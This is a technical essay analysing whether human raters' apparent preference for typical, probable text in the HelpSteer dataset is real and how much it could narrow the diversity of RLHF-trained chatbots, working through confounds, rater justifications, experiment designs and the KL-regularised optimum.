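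Suppose likelihood had a correlation of 0.53 with how conventional people find HelpSteer's answers, and the rest of its variation were unrelated to helpfulness. In the matched pairs, a lead of one standard deviation in likelihood adds 0.35 to the log-odds, so an answer with that lead wins 59% of the time. Under these assumptions, a lead of one standard deviation in typicality would add roughly 0.35 / 0.53, or 0.66, and the more typical answer would win 66% of the time. Raters would then like conventional text more than α suggests. However, length alone gives reason to doubt that the rest of the variation is unrelated to helpfulness.

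Acceptability also differs from typicality. "The committee will meet on Thursday" and "The walrus will meet on Thursday" are equally good English, but the second describes a less typical event. In *Hey, guess what* (2026), 330 people in one experiment and 575 in another rated how likely a follow-up event was in a given context. The study also collected ratings and surprisal from language models. This kind of typicality concerns what happens, while a base model's likelihood also depends on how the text describes it.

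HUSE (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) evaluates text generators by testing how well two measurements of each text together distinguish machine text from human text. The measurements are crowdworkers' judgements of how typical the text is and its length-normalised log-probability under the generator. HUSE treats them as complementary, so it doesn't establish that one can replace the other.

This check would take little work for HelpSteer. People could rate how conventional a few hundred of the responses are, without seeing the helpfulness scores, and the researchers could rerun the regression with those ratings in place of likelihood. If the ratings predicted helpfulness among equally correct answers of similar length, the argument that people prefer typical text would no longer depend on using a base model to measure typicality.

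## Does matching on correctness hold quality fixed?

Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer's correctness score as a proxy for a response's true quality. Their typicality weight α (0.57 or 0.65 among equally correct responses) therefore measures a taste for typical text only if those responses don't differ in some other way that raters value and that correlates with likelihood. A difference must meet both conditions to bias α. Raters may enjoy humour, for example, but that won't affect α if funny responses are about as probable as dull ones.

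### Qualities that the correctness score misses

Suppose raters value some quality q that the correctness score misses. Let δ be the amount that one point of q adds to the log-odds of a higher helpfulness score, and let b be the number of points of q that accompany each extra nat per token, on average. The regression then gives approximately

estimated α = true α + δ × b

Several things could be q, including coherence. If q is coherence, with invented values of 1.2 for δ and 0.25 for b, it adds 0.30 to the estimate, which is more than half of 0.57.

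| Quality | Does HelpSteer score it? | Likely link with likelihood | Effect on α if left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence and clarity | Yes, as coherence | Muddled text is hard to predict | Too large |
| Completeness | Partly, within correctness | Extra names and details are hard to predict | Too small |
| Relevance | Not separately | The prompt makes on-topic words easier to predict | Too large |
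| Formatting | No | Lists and headings follow regular patterns | Probably too large |
| Tone | No | Polite remarks are often stock phrases | Probably too large |

The links with likelihood in this table are educated guesses, but there is good reason to think raters care about the qualities themselves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, print the instructions for a later NVIDIA dataset, which define helpfulness as overall quality, including all the other scales and anything those scales miss. For that dataset's general-purpose prompts, preferred responses had 52% more bold text markers and 14% more list items than rejected ones.

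Under the same instructions, raters can use small grammatical errors and typos to choose between two responses that otherwise look equal. Because a typo is an improbable string of tokens, a rater who carefully follows this rule will favour the more probable response even if they have no preference for conventional writing. HelpSteer's instructions may have been different, but its raters also had to judge how useful a response was overall.

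The coherence, complexity and verbosity scores that Zhang and colleagues left out could all go straight into the regression:

log-odds that A is more helpful = α × Δℓ + δ₁ × Δcoherence + δ₂ × Δcomplexity + δ₃ × Δverbosity

A program could count list items and bold markers in the responses to control for formatting. Controlling for relevance and tone would require new ratings. Another team may have run a regression with some of these controls, but no such result is well known.

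Some indirect evidence suggests that HelpSteer's coherence scores wouldn't account for the whole estimate. When two matched responses differ by one standard deviation in likelihood, the likelier one has a 59% chance of being more helpful, which means likelihood explains about 4% of the variation in helpfulness between matched responses. Correctness leaves 27% of the total variation in helpfulness unexplained, so likelihood accounts for about 1% of the total. If coherence had a correlation of 0.5 with likelihood, it would have to explain about 4% of the total by itself to produce the whole estimate. But in HelpSteer, coherence, complexity and verbosity together add very little to what correctness explains.

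This calculation is rough because it combines figures for all responses with figures for matched pairs. It also accounts only for the coherence that raters recorded. Most HelpSteer responses scored near the top of the coherence scale, so two responses with a perfect 4 could still differ in clarity.

### Noisy correctness scores

Even if correctness were the only quality that mattered, equal scores wouldn't guarantee equal correctness. Suppose each score is the response's true correctness plus a random error. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real differences:

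reliability = Var(true correctness) / (Var(true correctness) + Var(error))

If true correctness and measurement error are both normally distributed, the variance in true correctness among responses with the same score is 1 − reliability times the variance among all responses. With a reliability of 0.6, 40% of the variance remains after matching.

Suppose true correctness has a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference in true correctness between two randomly chosen responses then has a standard deviation of 1.41 points. For two responses with the same score, that standard deviation is 0.89 points, so matching removes only about a third of the typical difference. For example, two responses that both scored 3 might have true correctness of 3.4 and 2.6.

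Likelihood can pick up some of this hidden gap, because a large base model often gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Suppose each point of true correctness raises average log-likelihood by 0.15 nats and raises the log-odds of a higher helpfulness score by 1. Differences in likelihood between matched responses have a standard deviation of 0.6, as in HelpSteer. In matched pairs, each nat of extra likelihood then accompanies

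0.15 × 2 × 0.4 / 0.6² = 0.33 points of true correctness

The regression would report an α of about 0.33 for raters who don't care about typicality at all.

Averaging several people's scores for each response reduces the problem. The average of k ratings, each with reliability ρ, has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The results below use the same invented assumptions.

| Ratings per response | Reliability of the average | True variance left after matching | False contribution to α |
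|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 18% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 12% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 6% | 0.05 |

Researchers could also test whether noise in the correctness ratings inflates α by averaging more ratings. If α fell steadily as they added ratings, noise was inflating it, though any part of α due to a real preference for typical text would remain.

HelpSteer had one annotator per response, so the dataset alone isn't enough to estimate the reliability of its ratings. HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) describes HelpSteer as substantially noisy. It cites a test in which reward models had to tell good chatbot answers from great ones. Models trained on HelpSteer got at most 60% right, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 got over 80%. The two datasets also have different prompts and responses, so rating errors may not explain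 the whole difference. Still, 0.6 doesn't look like a pessimistic guess for HelpSteer's reliability.

Comparing responses to the same prompt makes this problem slightly worse. A model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similarly good or bad, depending on how hard the prompt is, so true correctness varies less within a prompt while measurement error stays as large. If 30% of the variance in true correctness lies between prompts, a reliability of 0.6 overall becomes 0.51 within a prompt. Matching then leaves 49% of the within-prompt variance in true correctness.

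But the false contribution could be much smaller than these figures suggest, because the same person scored a response's correctness and its helpfulness. A rater who wrongly believed a date was right would probably have scored both too high. The correctness score then reflects the same belief that affected the helpfulness score. Matching would miss only careless slips and differences too fine for a five-point scale. Disagreement between raters, the usual measure in reliability studies, would exaggerate the problem.

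### When familiar answers seem more correct

The opposite risk is that matching removes part of the effect that Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure. They cite psychological research on processing fluency suggesting that people find text more truthful when it is easy to read. If so, familiar wording raises the correctness score as well as the helpfulness score, and comparing only responses with equal correctness scores excludes that part of the effect.

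Suppose that an extra nat per token adds 0.2 points to the correctness score of an equally accurate response, and that each point of correctness adds 1.5 to the log-odds of a higher helpfulness score. More typical wording then adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30 to those log-odds per nat by raising perceived correctness. If α among matched pairs is 0.57, the full effect is 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87.

Matching would also pair responses of unequal merit. A familiar response that deserves 2.9 and an unfamiliar one that deserves 3.1 could both get a 3. If raters then notice the difference when they score helpfulness, the unfamiliar response wins more often than it would against an equally good one, and the estimate of α falls further.

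The effect a researcher should measure depends on the question. A researcher worried about mode collapse should want the full effect, because training a chatbot on helpfulness scores rewards familiar wording regardless of why raters scored it highly. But dropping the match on correctness would bring wrong and garbled answers back into the comparison. People who check each claim against an answer key would give a better measure of correctness, since easy reading is less likely to sway them.

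Coherence raises the same difficulty. Readers may find a sentence clear because its phrases are familiar, so controlling for coherence could remove some of the taste for typical text. Leaving coherence out could overstate that taste, so α is worth reporting with and without the control. The two values would give a rough range, though missing details and noisy scores could still put the true value outside it.

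Omitted qualities and noisy scores mostly push α up, while controlling for too much pushes it down. The HelpSteer data can't show which effect is larger, so 0.57 could be too high or too low as an estimate of raters' taste for typical text.

### The reasons raters give

Raters' explanations of why they preferred a response may not settle the matter. For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's annotators wrote a short justification for each choice, usually about four sentences. Wang and colleagues counted keywords in 6,618 of these justifications, such as "accurate" for correctness and "clear" for coherence. They also had a language model classify what each justification discussed. In 2025, the HelpSteer3-Preference team counted keywords from the same lists in the HelpSteer2 justifications and got very different results.

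| Topic of the justification | Keyword count, 2024 | Keyword count, 2025 | Language model's classification, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 39.2% | 77.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 66.5% | 30.3% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 46.5% | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 17.1% | 8.0% |

Neither paper explains the conflict. The 2025 count may have used a larger set of justifications, but longer texts can't be the reason, because the justifications averaged 483 characters in 2025 and 494 in 2024. The conflict is a problem because coherence is the most obvious control missing from the HelpSteer regression. Raters hardly ever mention coherence by the first count, but mention it about as often as correctness by the second. Some keywords are also poor evidence of a rater's reason. For example, "list" counts towards coherence even if the rater only mentions that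 the user asked for a list.

The language model's classifications are more informative about style. It labelled 38.0% of justifications as discussing how well written the responses were, 13.5% as discussing their structure, and only 5.9% as mentioning stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour. But none of the classification questions covered whether a response was familiar, conventional or predictable. A rater who preferred such responses would probably have praised them as clear or well written.

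The annotators also knew which reasons NVIDIA wanted, because their instructions told them to consider instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to choose the shorter response if everything else was equal. Wang and colleagues take the scarcity of stylistic reasons as a sign that this guidance worked, but it may have changed only how annotators explained their choices, not the choices themselves. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the rules also told annotators to avoid vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that", so an annotator who simply liked the sound of one response had no acceptable way to write that down.

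People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 online participants compared pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers secretly swapped four of each participant's choices, then asked for a justification as if the participant had picked the other answer. Thirty-nine participants noticed none of the swaps. The justifications they wrote for answers they had rejected were similar in length and timing to those for their actual choices.

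Some of these justifications fit the participant's original choice, so people hadn't always lost track of what they liked. HelpSteer's trained contractors might also notice more swaps than online participants do. Still, a plausible reason is weak evidence of what caused a choice, especially if the cause is as hard to notice as predictable wording.

### Changing the wording while keeping the content

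An experiment could avoid most of these problems by asking people to choose between two versions of the same answer, one worded more predictably than the other. It is unclear whether anyone has tested likelihood this way, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design to test five other features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. People compared the two rewrites and never saw the original. This matters because a language model also makes unrequested changes when it rewrites a text. Comparing the original with a rewrite would mix those changes up with the feature, while two rewrites should have many of the unrequested changes in common. An experiment on likelihood would need this precaution even more, since a chatbot's rewriting may make any text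 more predictable.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The version with more jargon won 20.9% of the time, which matches 19 wins in the 91 pairs left after ties and split votes. The 95% margin of error is about 8 points. The longer version won 33.7% of the time.

Ordinary preference data had shown the opposite result for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. Those pairs alone would suggest that people slightly like jargon. But technical terms in ordinary answers may often come with expertise and detail, which people do like.

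Confounding may not explain the whole reversal, since Skywork's labels come partly from machines and the experiment added a lot of jargon. In one example, a plain statement that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure became "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Few chatbot answers contain that much jargon, so an experiment on likelihood should keep its changes within the range found in normal answers. A gap much larger than the 0.6 nats per token typical of HelpSteer's matched pairs would probably require strange prose that people dislike for other reasons.

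People's preference for structure was stronger in the experiment. The structured response was preferred in 65.5% of the Skywork pairs. In the controlled pairs, reward models chose it 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. However, the prompt printed in the appendix for removing structure is the one for removing flattery. This may be a copying error, but if the researchers used that prompt, the controlled pairs didn't isolate structure.

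A likelihood experiment could follow these steps:

1. Have a language model write a dozen or so rewordings of one answer, keeping every claim, the format and the approximate length.
2. Score them with several base models from different developers, and keep pairs that differ by about 0.6 nats per token and that all the models rank the same way.
3. Have one group of people check that the two versions make the same claims and rate how clear each one is.
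4. Have other people choose the version they prefer.

If α is 0.57 and all of it reflects a taste for typical wording, the more probable version should win about 59% of the time. That figure should fall to about 54% if half of α comes from hidden differences in quality, and to 50% if all of it does. An experiment would need about 240 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 59%, and about 1,000 to detect 54% as reliably. The jargon experiment's 100 pairs per feature were enough to detect a very large effect but would be too few to distinguish these possibilities.

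The clarity ratings in the third step matter because improbable wording is often harder to follow. If the more probable version wins only when people also find it clearer, raters are probably responding to ease of reading. A win when the two versions are equally clear would be much stronger evidence that raters prefer typical text. Collecting several ratings per version would keep noise in the clarity scores from causing the same problem as noise in the correctness scores.

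Researchers could also start from pairs that people have already judged. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* sampled 500 human-labelled pairs for each bias it studied, then altered the responses to see whether language-model judges changed their verdicts. To test how likelihood affects human preferences, a researcher could reword the losing response in more predictable language and count how often new raters prefer it. This would show whether typical wording can overturn a real preference, which is harder than breaking a tie.

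Reward models would be a poor substitute for people here. Those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on the controlled pairs chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time, far more often than people did.

A simpler first step would be to score Bharadwaj and colleagues' published pairs with a base model. Their jargon pairs probably differ in likelihood already, since rare technical terms tend to be improbable. If people disliked jargon more when the gap in likelihood was larger, that would be consistent with a preference for typical wording, though they could also dislike jargon because most readers find it hard to understand.

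## How much narrowing would a preference of this size cause?

If the HelpSteer estimate is right, raters have a typicality weight α of 0.57. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula for how a chatbot trained on such raters' choices would differ from its reference policy. The formula follows from its assumptions, but the amount of narrowing it predicts depends on a unit conversion that the paper doesn't make.

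### The derivation

RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

E_π[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The best possible π is the reference policy reweighted by reward, as in the batch experiment by Tan and colleagues:

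π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes

β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. The first term is a constant, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximum. DPO aims at the same π* under its own assumptions.

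Now insert a reward that includes a taste for typical text, r = r_true + α log π_ref + ε. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns the typicality term into π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise ε is the same for every response to a prompt, so Z absorbs it. This leaves

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is zero, γ is 1 and the reference probabilities keep their original weight. Any positive α raises γ above 1, which widens the gaps between probable and improbable responses.

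The 1 in this formula comes from the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the penalty into a bonus for entropy, which favours variety, and a bonus for responses that the reference policy finds probable. Both bonuses have weight β. Raters' taste adds α to the weight of the second bonus only, so the ratio of the second weight to the first is (β + α)/β, which is γ.

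### A lower temperature

Raising probabilities to the power γ and rescaling them to sum to 1 is the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ. A γ of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5.

This temperature applies to whole responses, whereas a chatbot's temperature setting applies to one token at a time. Suppose half of a model's coffee jokes begin with "My" and are all the same joke, while the other half begin with "Why" and are split evenly among ten jokes. At a token-level temperature of 0.5, the two opening words remain equally likely, so the "My" joke keeps its 50% share. Applying the same temperature to whole jokes squares their relative probabilities, which raises the "My" joke's share to 91%. Sharpening whole sequences in this way reduces variety, but it can improve answers to questions that have a right answer. *When are likely answers right?*, a 2026 conference paper, found that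 methods which do this often produced more correct answers than low-temperature sampling did.

True quality usually matters far more than γ. With β at 0.1, a half-point advantage in r_true multiplies a response's odds by e^5, or about 148. Among equally good responses that factor is 1, so their relative odds depend only on the reference probabilities and γ. This is why Zhang and colleagues expect the most damage in jokes, stories and other tasks with many good answers.

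### Total and average likelihood give different exponents

This derivation uses the total log-likelihood of a response, whereas the HelpSteer estimate of α applies to the *average* per token. For a response of T tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.57/T on the total, so for responses of equal length

γ = 1 + α / (β × T)

The conversion and the figures below are not in their paper, but are based on its estimate for Llama. The example starts with two equally good answers, A and B. The reference policy gives A three times the probability of B, so A has 75% of their combined probability.

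| β | How α is applied | γ | Odds of A to B after training | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | At face value, to the total | 6.7 | 1,570 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | Divided over 200 tokens | 1.03 | 3.1 to 1 | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | Divided over 10 tokens | 1.57 | 5.6 to 1 | 84.9% |
| 0.01 | At face value, to the total | 58 | About 5 × 10²⁷ to 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | Divided over 200 tokens | 1.29 | 4.1 to 1 | 80.4% |
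| 0.01 | Divided over 10 tokens | 6.7 | 1,570 to 1 | 99.9% |

With β at 0.1, the face-value reading all but eliminates B, while the converted weight barely changes the odds between two 200-token answers.

The limitations section of the paper by Zhang and colleagues covers their prompting method's computing requirements and its dependence on capable models, but not this difference in units. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* discusses the same optimum without mentioning the difference. Someone else may have raised it, but no such criticism is well known.

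A result by Chen and colleagues provides a check that doesn't depend on the units. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, perfect training gives

odds after training = odds before training × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Under the converted weight, raters would choose the more probable of the two 200-token answers 50.08% of the time. Raising the corresponding odds to the tenth power and multiplying by 3 gives 3.1, as in the table. The face-value reading requires raters to choose A 65% of the time when it leads by only 1.1 nats in total, which is not what the regression on HelpSteer found.

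### An exponent near 1 can still matter

Raters' taste still affects long answers when γ is 1.03, because the probabilities of two long answers usually differ by more than a factor of 3. In HelpSteer's matched pairs, a lead of one standard deviation is more than 120 nats over 200 tokens, and raters prefer the response with that lead at odds of 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which makes the response 33 times more probable relative to its rival than it was before.

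The effect on a chatbot's output as a whole depends on how much its possible responses vary in average log-likelihood. If the averages follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and all responses have the same length, a taste for typical text moves the mean of the curve by

(α / β) × s²

With β = 0.1 again, if s is 0.1 nats per token, the mean rises by 0.057 nats per token and the perplexity of a typical response under the reference policy falls by about 6%. That is a real loss of variety, but far smaller than in a model that tells the same joke five times in a row. If s is 0.44, the value implied by HelpSteer's matched pairs, the mean rises by 1.1 nats per token and perplexity falls by two-thirds. For 200-token responses, γ is 1.03 in both cases.

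The larger value of s is probably too high for responses of equal length, since HelpSteer's responses vary a lot in length. A shift of 1.1 nats per token would also take the chatbot well outside the range of text that the raters scored, and raters might no longer prefer more probable text there. But even with the smaller value of s, 0.1, perplexity falls by about 43% when β is 0.01.

The conversion also does little to reduce narrowing for very short answers. For a one-token answer, the total and the average are the same, so γ would be 6.7 with β at 0.1, provided that raters treat one-word answers as they treat HelpSteer's much longer ones. Zhang and colleagues' example of naming a US state is close to this case. When they asked for a state directly, the answer was California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%.

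Sharpening alone doesn't explain those figures well. A power greater than 1 widens the probability gaps between equally good answers but can't change their order. In the pretraining corpus that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison, New York was the most frequent state, ahead of California, so sharpening should have favoured New York. The corpus counts may be misleading, because "New York" is also a city and a count of mentions isn't the probability that a base model would give it as an answer. Sampling answers from the base model would be an easy way to settle this.

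### What value does β have?

Published values of β differ by a factor of a thousand. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. *PrAg-PO* (2026), a study of training on mathematics, tried 0.04, which it describes as the original setting in TRL, a widely used training library. The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. Putting these values directly into the formula for 200-token responses would give a γ between 1.003 (at β = 1) and 3.85 (at β = 0.001). An exponent of 3.85 turns odds of 3 to 1 into 69 to 1.

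However, these numbers aren't directly comparable, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. Xiao and colleagues point out that dividing the reward by β and setting the penalty to 1 gives an equivalent objective, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The estimate of 0.57 applies to a scale on which one point of reward multiplies raters' odds by 2.7. If a developer rescales the reward model's scores before training, α changes too, and the published β no longer fits the formula. Mathematics training is even less comparable, since its rewards needn't come from raters. Readers can't infer a commercial chatbot's settings from any of these values.

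### The other assumptions

The formula also treats the base model as the reference policy. In practice the reference policy is often the model produced by SFT, while the raters' taste in the formula is still for text that the base model finds probable. The optimum then becomes

π* ∝ π_SFT × π_base^(α/β) × e^(r_true/β)

and there is no longer a single exponent. Here α is again the weight on the total. Suppose the base model favours answer A by 3 to 1, but SFT has reversed this, so that the reference policy favours B by 3 to 1. For equally good 10-token answers with β at 0.1, raters' taste for A multiplies its odds by 1.87 and lifts its share from 25% to 38%. The output has become *more* varied. A preference for typical text always narrows the output only if the reference policy has the same favourites as the raters.

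Another assumption is that the reward model learns raters' taste exactly. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models chose jargon much more often than people did, so a reward model could easily exaggerate or miss a preference this slight. If it learned twice the true weight, γ − 1 would double.

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. Chen and colleagues calculated how often perfectly trained models would give the preferred response in Alpaca Farm the higher total likelihood. The median over a range of β values was 99% for both Zephyr 7B DPO and Llama 2 7B Chat, but the actual models did so only 42% and 40% of the time. The formula for π* therefore describes poorly how these models rank fixed pairs. It could still describe what they write better, because RLHF trains on a model's own responses, and the ranked responses were written by other systems.

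Failing to reach the optimum can also mean more narrowing. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β can cause mode collapse when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the ideal distribution. Reward then outweighs closeness to the base model, and training tends towards narrow policies that score well. This prediction is qualitative, so we can't use it to calculate how much to add to γ.

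When answers differ in length, the direction of the effect can depend on whether α applies to the average or the total log-likelihood. In the earlier invented example, the 200-token answer's log-likelihood was 225 nats lower than the 50-token answer's in total but 0.675 nats per token higher on average. With β at 0.1, applying α to the average multiplies the longer answer's odds by 47. Applying α to the total would penalise the longer answer by 128 points of reward, and raters would practically never choose it. Raters often prefer longer answers, which is another reason to reject the face-value reading.

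The claim about ties also requires equal true quality. Zhang and colleagues say that approximate equality is enough if the differences stay within some bound, but they don't calculate the bound. For the two 200-token answers at 3 to 1, raters' taste adds about 0.003 points of reward, so B needs to be only that much better to cancel it. If one response is a standard deviation higher in likelihood, the other needs to be about 0.35 points better. How close in quality two jokes must be to count as "equally good" therefore depends heavily on how far apart they are in likelihood.

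### Narrowing without a taste for typical text

Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF can favour the majority more strongly than raters do, even with a perfect reward model. With β at 1, the trained model's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If raters prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, and the reference policy already favours apples by 3 to 1, the trained model favours them by 7 to 1. It therefore chooses apples 87.5% of the time, compared with 70% for the raters and 75% for the reference policy. If the reference policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the trained model will too. Xiao and colleagues call the resulting neglect of minority preferences *preference collapse*.

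Their experiments are less convincing as evidence of lost variety. They had a model write two responses to each prompt and calculated the first one's share of the pair's combined probability. Under the reference policy, this share was usually close to 0 or 1, which they suspect is due to differences in length. Even a very diverse model would produce such extreme shares, because two long strings rarely have similar probabilities. A share near 1 therefore doesn't mean that the model nearly always writes that response.

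Xiao and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which removes the reference policy's influence. One small model then produced text with a perplexity of about 2,340, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. The reference policy passes on its biases, but it also keeps the model writing recognisable language. A modified version that kept some of its influence matched the reward model's preferences 29% to 41% better than ordinary RLHF, by the researchers' own measure.

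GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of variety to the optimum itself. Probabilities depend exponentially on reward, so small differences in reward become very large differences in probability when β is small. With β at 0.01, a reward gap of 0.35 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward text by about 10¹⁵, whether the gap comes from a preference for typical text, a real difference in quality or a quirk of the reward model.

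*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) makes a similar point about a model's problem-solving strategies and gives a lower bound on the final share of the best one. If that strategy starts at 10% and beats every other by half a point, its share rises to at least 94% when β is 0.1. By contrast, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty prevents mode collapse, with a proof that every response that starts with some probability keeps some. However, the proof allows that probability to be one in 10²⁷, which is too low for any user to ever see the response.

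Zhang and colleagues have a stronger case when rewards are exactly equal. If α is zero and A and B have the same reward, GX-Chen and colleagues show that training leaves their odds at 3 to 1 whatever the value of β, because the penalty preserves the reference policy's bias without strengthening it. A taste for typical text could therefore explain narrowing among tied answers that this result alone can't. This advantage is limited, because a reward model seldom gives two different jokes exactly the same score.

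Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty matters. RLHF uses the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the responses that the trained model writes. It penalises the model heavily for writing responses that the reference policy would almost never write, but less heavily for dropping some of the responses that the reference policy would write. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to this weaker penalty and recommends the forward divergence, which averages over the target's responses, as the ideal. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the relative scales of rewards and reference probabilities.

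The mathematics supports them if the model can reach π*. In an example with two clusters of good outputs, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* finds a reward for which the reverse penalty recovers both exactly. But *ARMOR* (2026) measured both divergences in real training and found that raising β sharply reduced the reverse one, while the forward one fell much more slowly. A model can stay close to its reference policy by the measure used in training and still lose some of that policy's variety.

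Without a penalty, the pressure towards a single answer is stronger. Maximising average reward gives no credit for variety, so the best policy always picks the highest-scoring response, even if 51% of raters prefer it and 49% prefer another. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to this objective and treats the penalty as merely opposing it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. In the *PrAg-PO* experiment, raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. Much of this work concerns planning, mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, so raters' tastes can't have caused the narrowing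 it describes.

Removing raters' preference for typical text would do little to make good responses equally probable. For 200-token responses, it would lower γ only from 1.03 to 1, leaving A three times as probable as B. GX-Chen and colleagues' method instead raises the rewards of good but improbable responses until all the good ones are equally probable at the optimum. With β at 0.1, B needs an extra 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11 points, to become as probable as A. In the formula for γ, this amounts to setting α to −β among good responses, which lowers γ to 0.

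## Does this preference explain the loss of diversity in trained models?

Most studies that compare chatbots with the base models behind them find that the chatbots give less varied answers. Zhang and colleagues blame raters' taste for typical text, but a loss of diversity fits several rival explanations equally well. Their account also makes more specific predictions:

1. Answers should become more probable under a base model, mainly during preference training, because that is when raters' choices enter.
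2. Reward models trained on those choices should score probable text higher than equally good improbable text.
3. A chatbot trained on preference data with this taste removed should keep more of its diversity.

### Predictability at each stage

Stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini collected from two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, provide a test of the first prediction. The model from each training stage wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, which gave 1,389 usable stories. The researchers measured each story's predictability in two ways. The outside view is the story's surprisal per token under the other family's base model. The family view is its surprisal under its own family's fully trained model minus its surprisal under that family's base model, so a negative value means that training made the story more predictable to the model.

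| Stage that wrote the stories | OLMo-2, outside view | Zephyr, outside view | OLMo-2, family view | Zephyr, family view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats | 2.105 nats | +0.434 | +0.243 |
| SFT | −9.2% | −24.9% | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| DPO | −7.0% | −24.0% | −0.567 | −0.325 |
| Final | −7.7% | same model as DPO | −0.581 | same model as DPO |

In the outside view, SFT accounts for the whole drop, and DPO made the stories slightly less predictable, by about 0.04 nats per token in OLMo-2 and 0.02 in Zephyr. At a β of 0.1, the formula with the exponent γ allowed for a shift towards predictable text of 0.06 to 1.1 nats per token. These results are evidence against a net shift near the top of that range, but ten prompts are too few to rule out one near the bottom.

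At least for Zephyr, the preference data did lean towards more probable text. Its DPO stage used UltraFeedback, where the preferred response is also the more probable one in nearly 60% of pairs. However, DPO rewards everything that distinguishes preferred responses, including specific details that are improbable under a base model, so other features could cancel out a pull towards typical text.

The family view seems to give a different result, since the writing became more familiar at SFT and again at DPO for all ten prompts. But this score reflects whatever text training made more likely, for any reason. If raters had rewarded puns, stories full of puns would have become more familiar too. A model also predicts its own samples well, which exaggerates the differences at the two ends of the table. OLMo-2's SFT and DPO stories avoid that problem because neither scoring model wrote them, and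 their scores still moved from −0.121 to −0.567.

Some of this familiarity comes from a style that chatbots share. To remove it, Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted each story's familiarity to the other model family. The gap between the least and most familiar stages fell from 1.015 to 0.692 nats in OLMo-2 and from 0.569 to 0.261 nats in Zephyr. Raters' shared preference for conventional text should push different families towards the same text, so it does not obviously explain changes peculiar to one family.

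The outside view depends on the corrected scoring, which puts the prompt before each story. Before rescoring, the researchers wrote down this fix and their prediction that OLMo-2's drop would be about 7% to 10%, and it was. The study is also limited to two model families of one size and to stories cut off at 220 tokens, some of which stop mid-sentence.

### Where diversity falls

Predictable writing can still be varied, since a model could write a hundred conventional stories with different plots. Other researchers have directly measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ.

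In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) sampled ten answers per prompt from each training stage of OLMo-2 and fed them one after another to a separate base model. If the answers are alike, the last one becomes easier to predict once the model has seen the others. Their diversity score is the surprisal that remains, multiplied by a coherence term so that random noise doesn't count as diversity. They preregistered the prediction that DPO would lower the score because preference data carry typicality bias.

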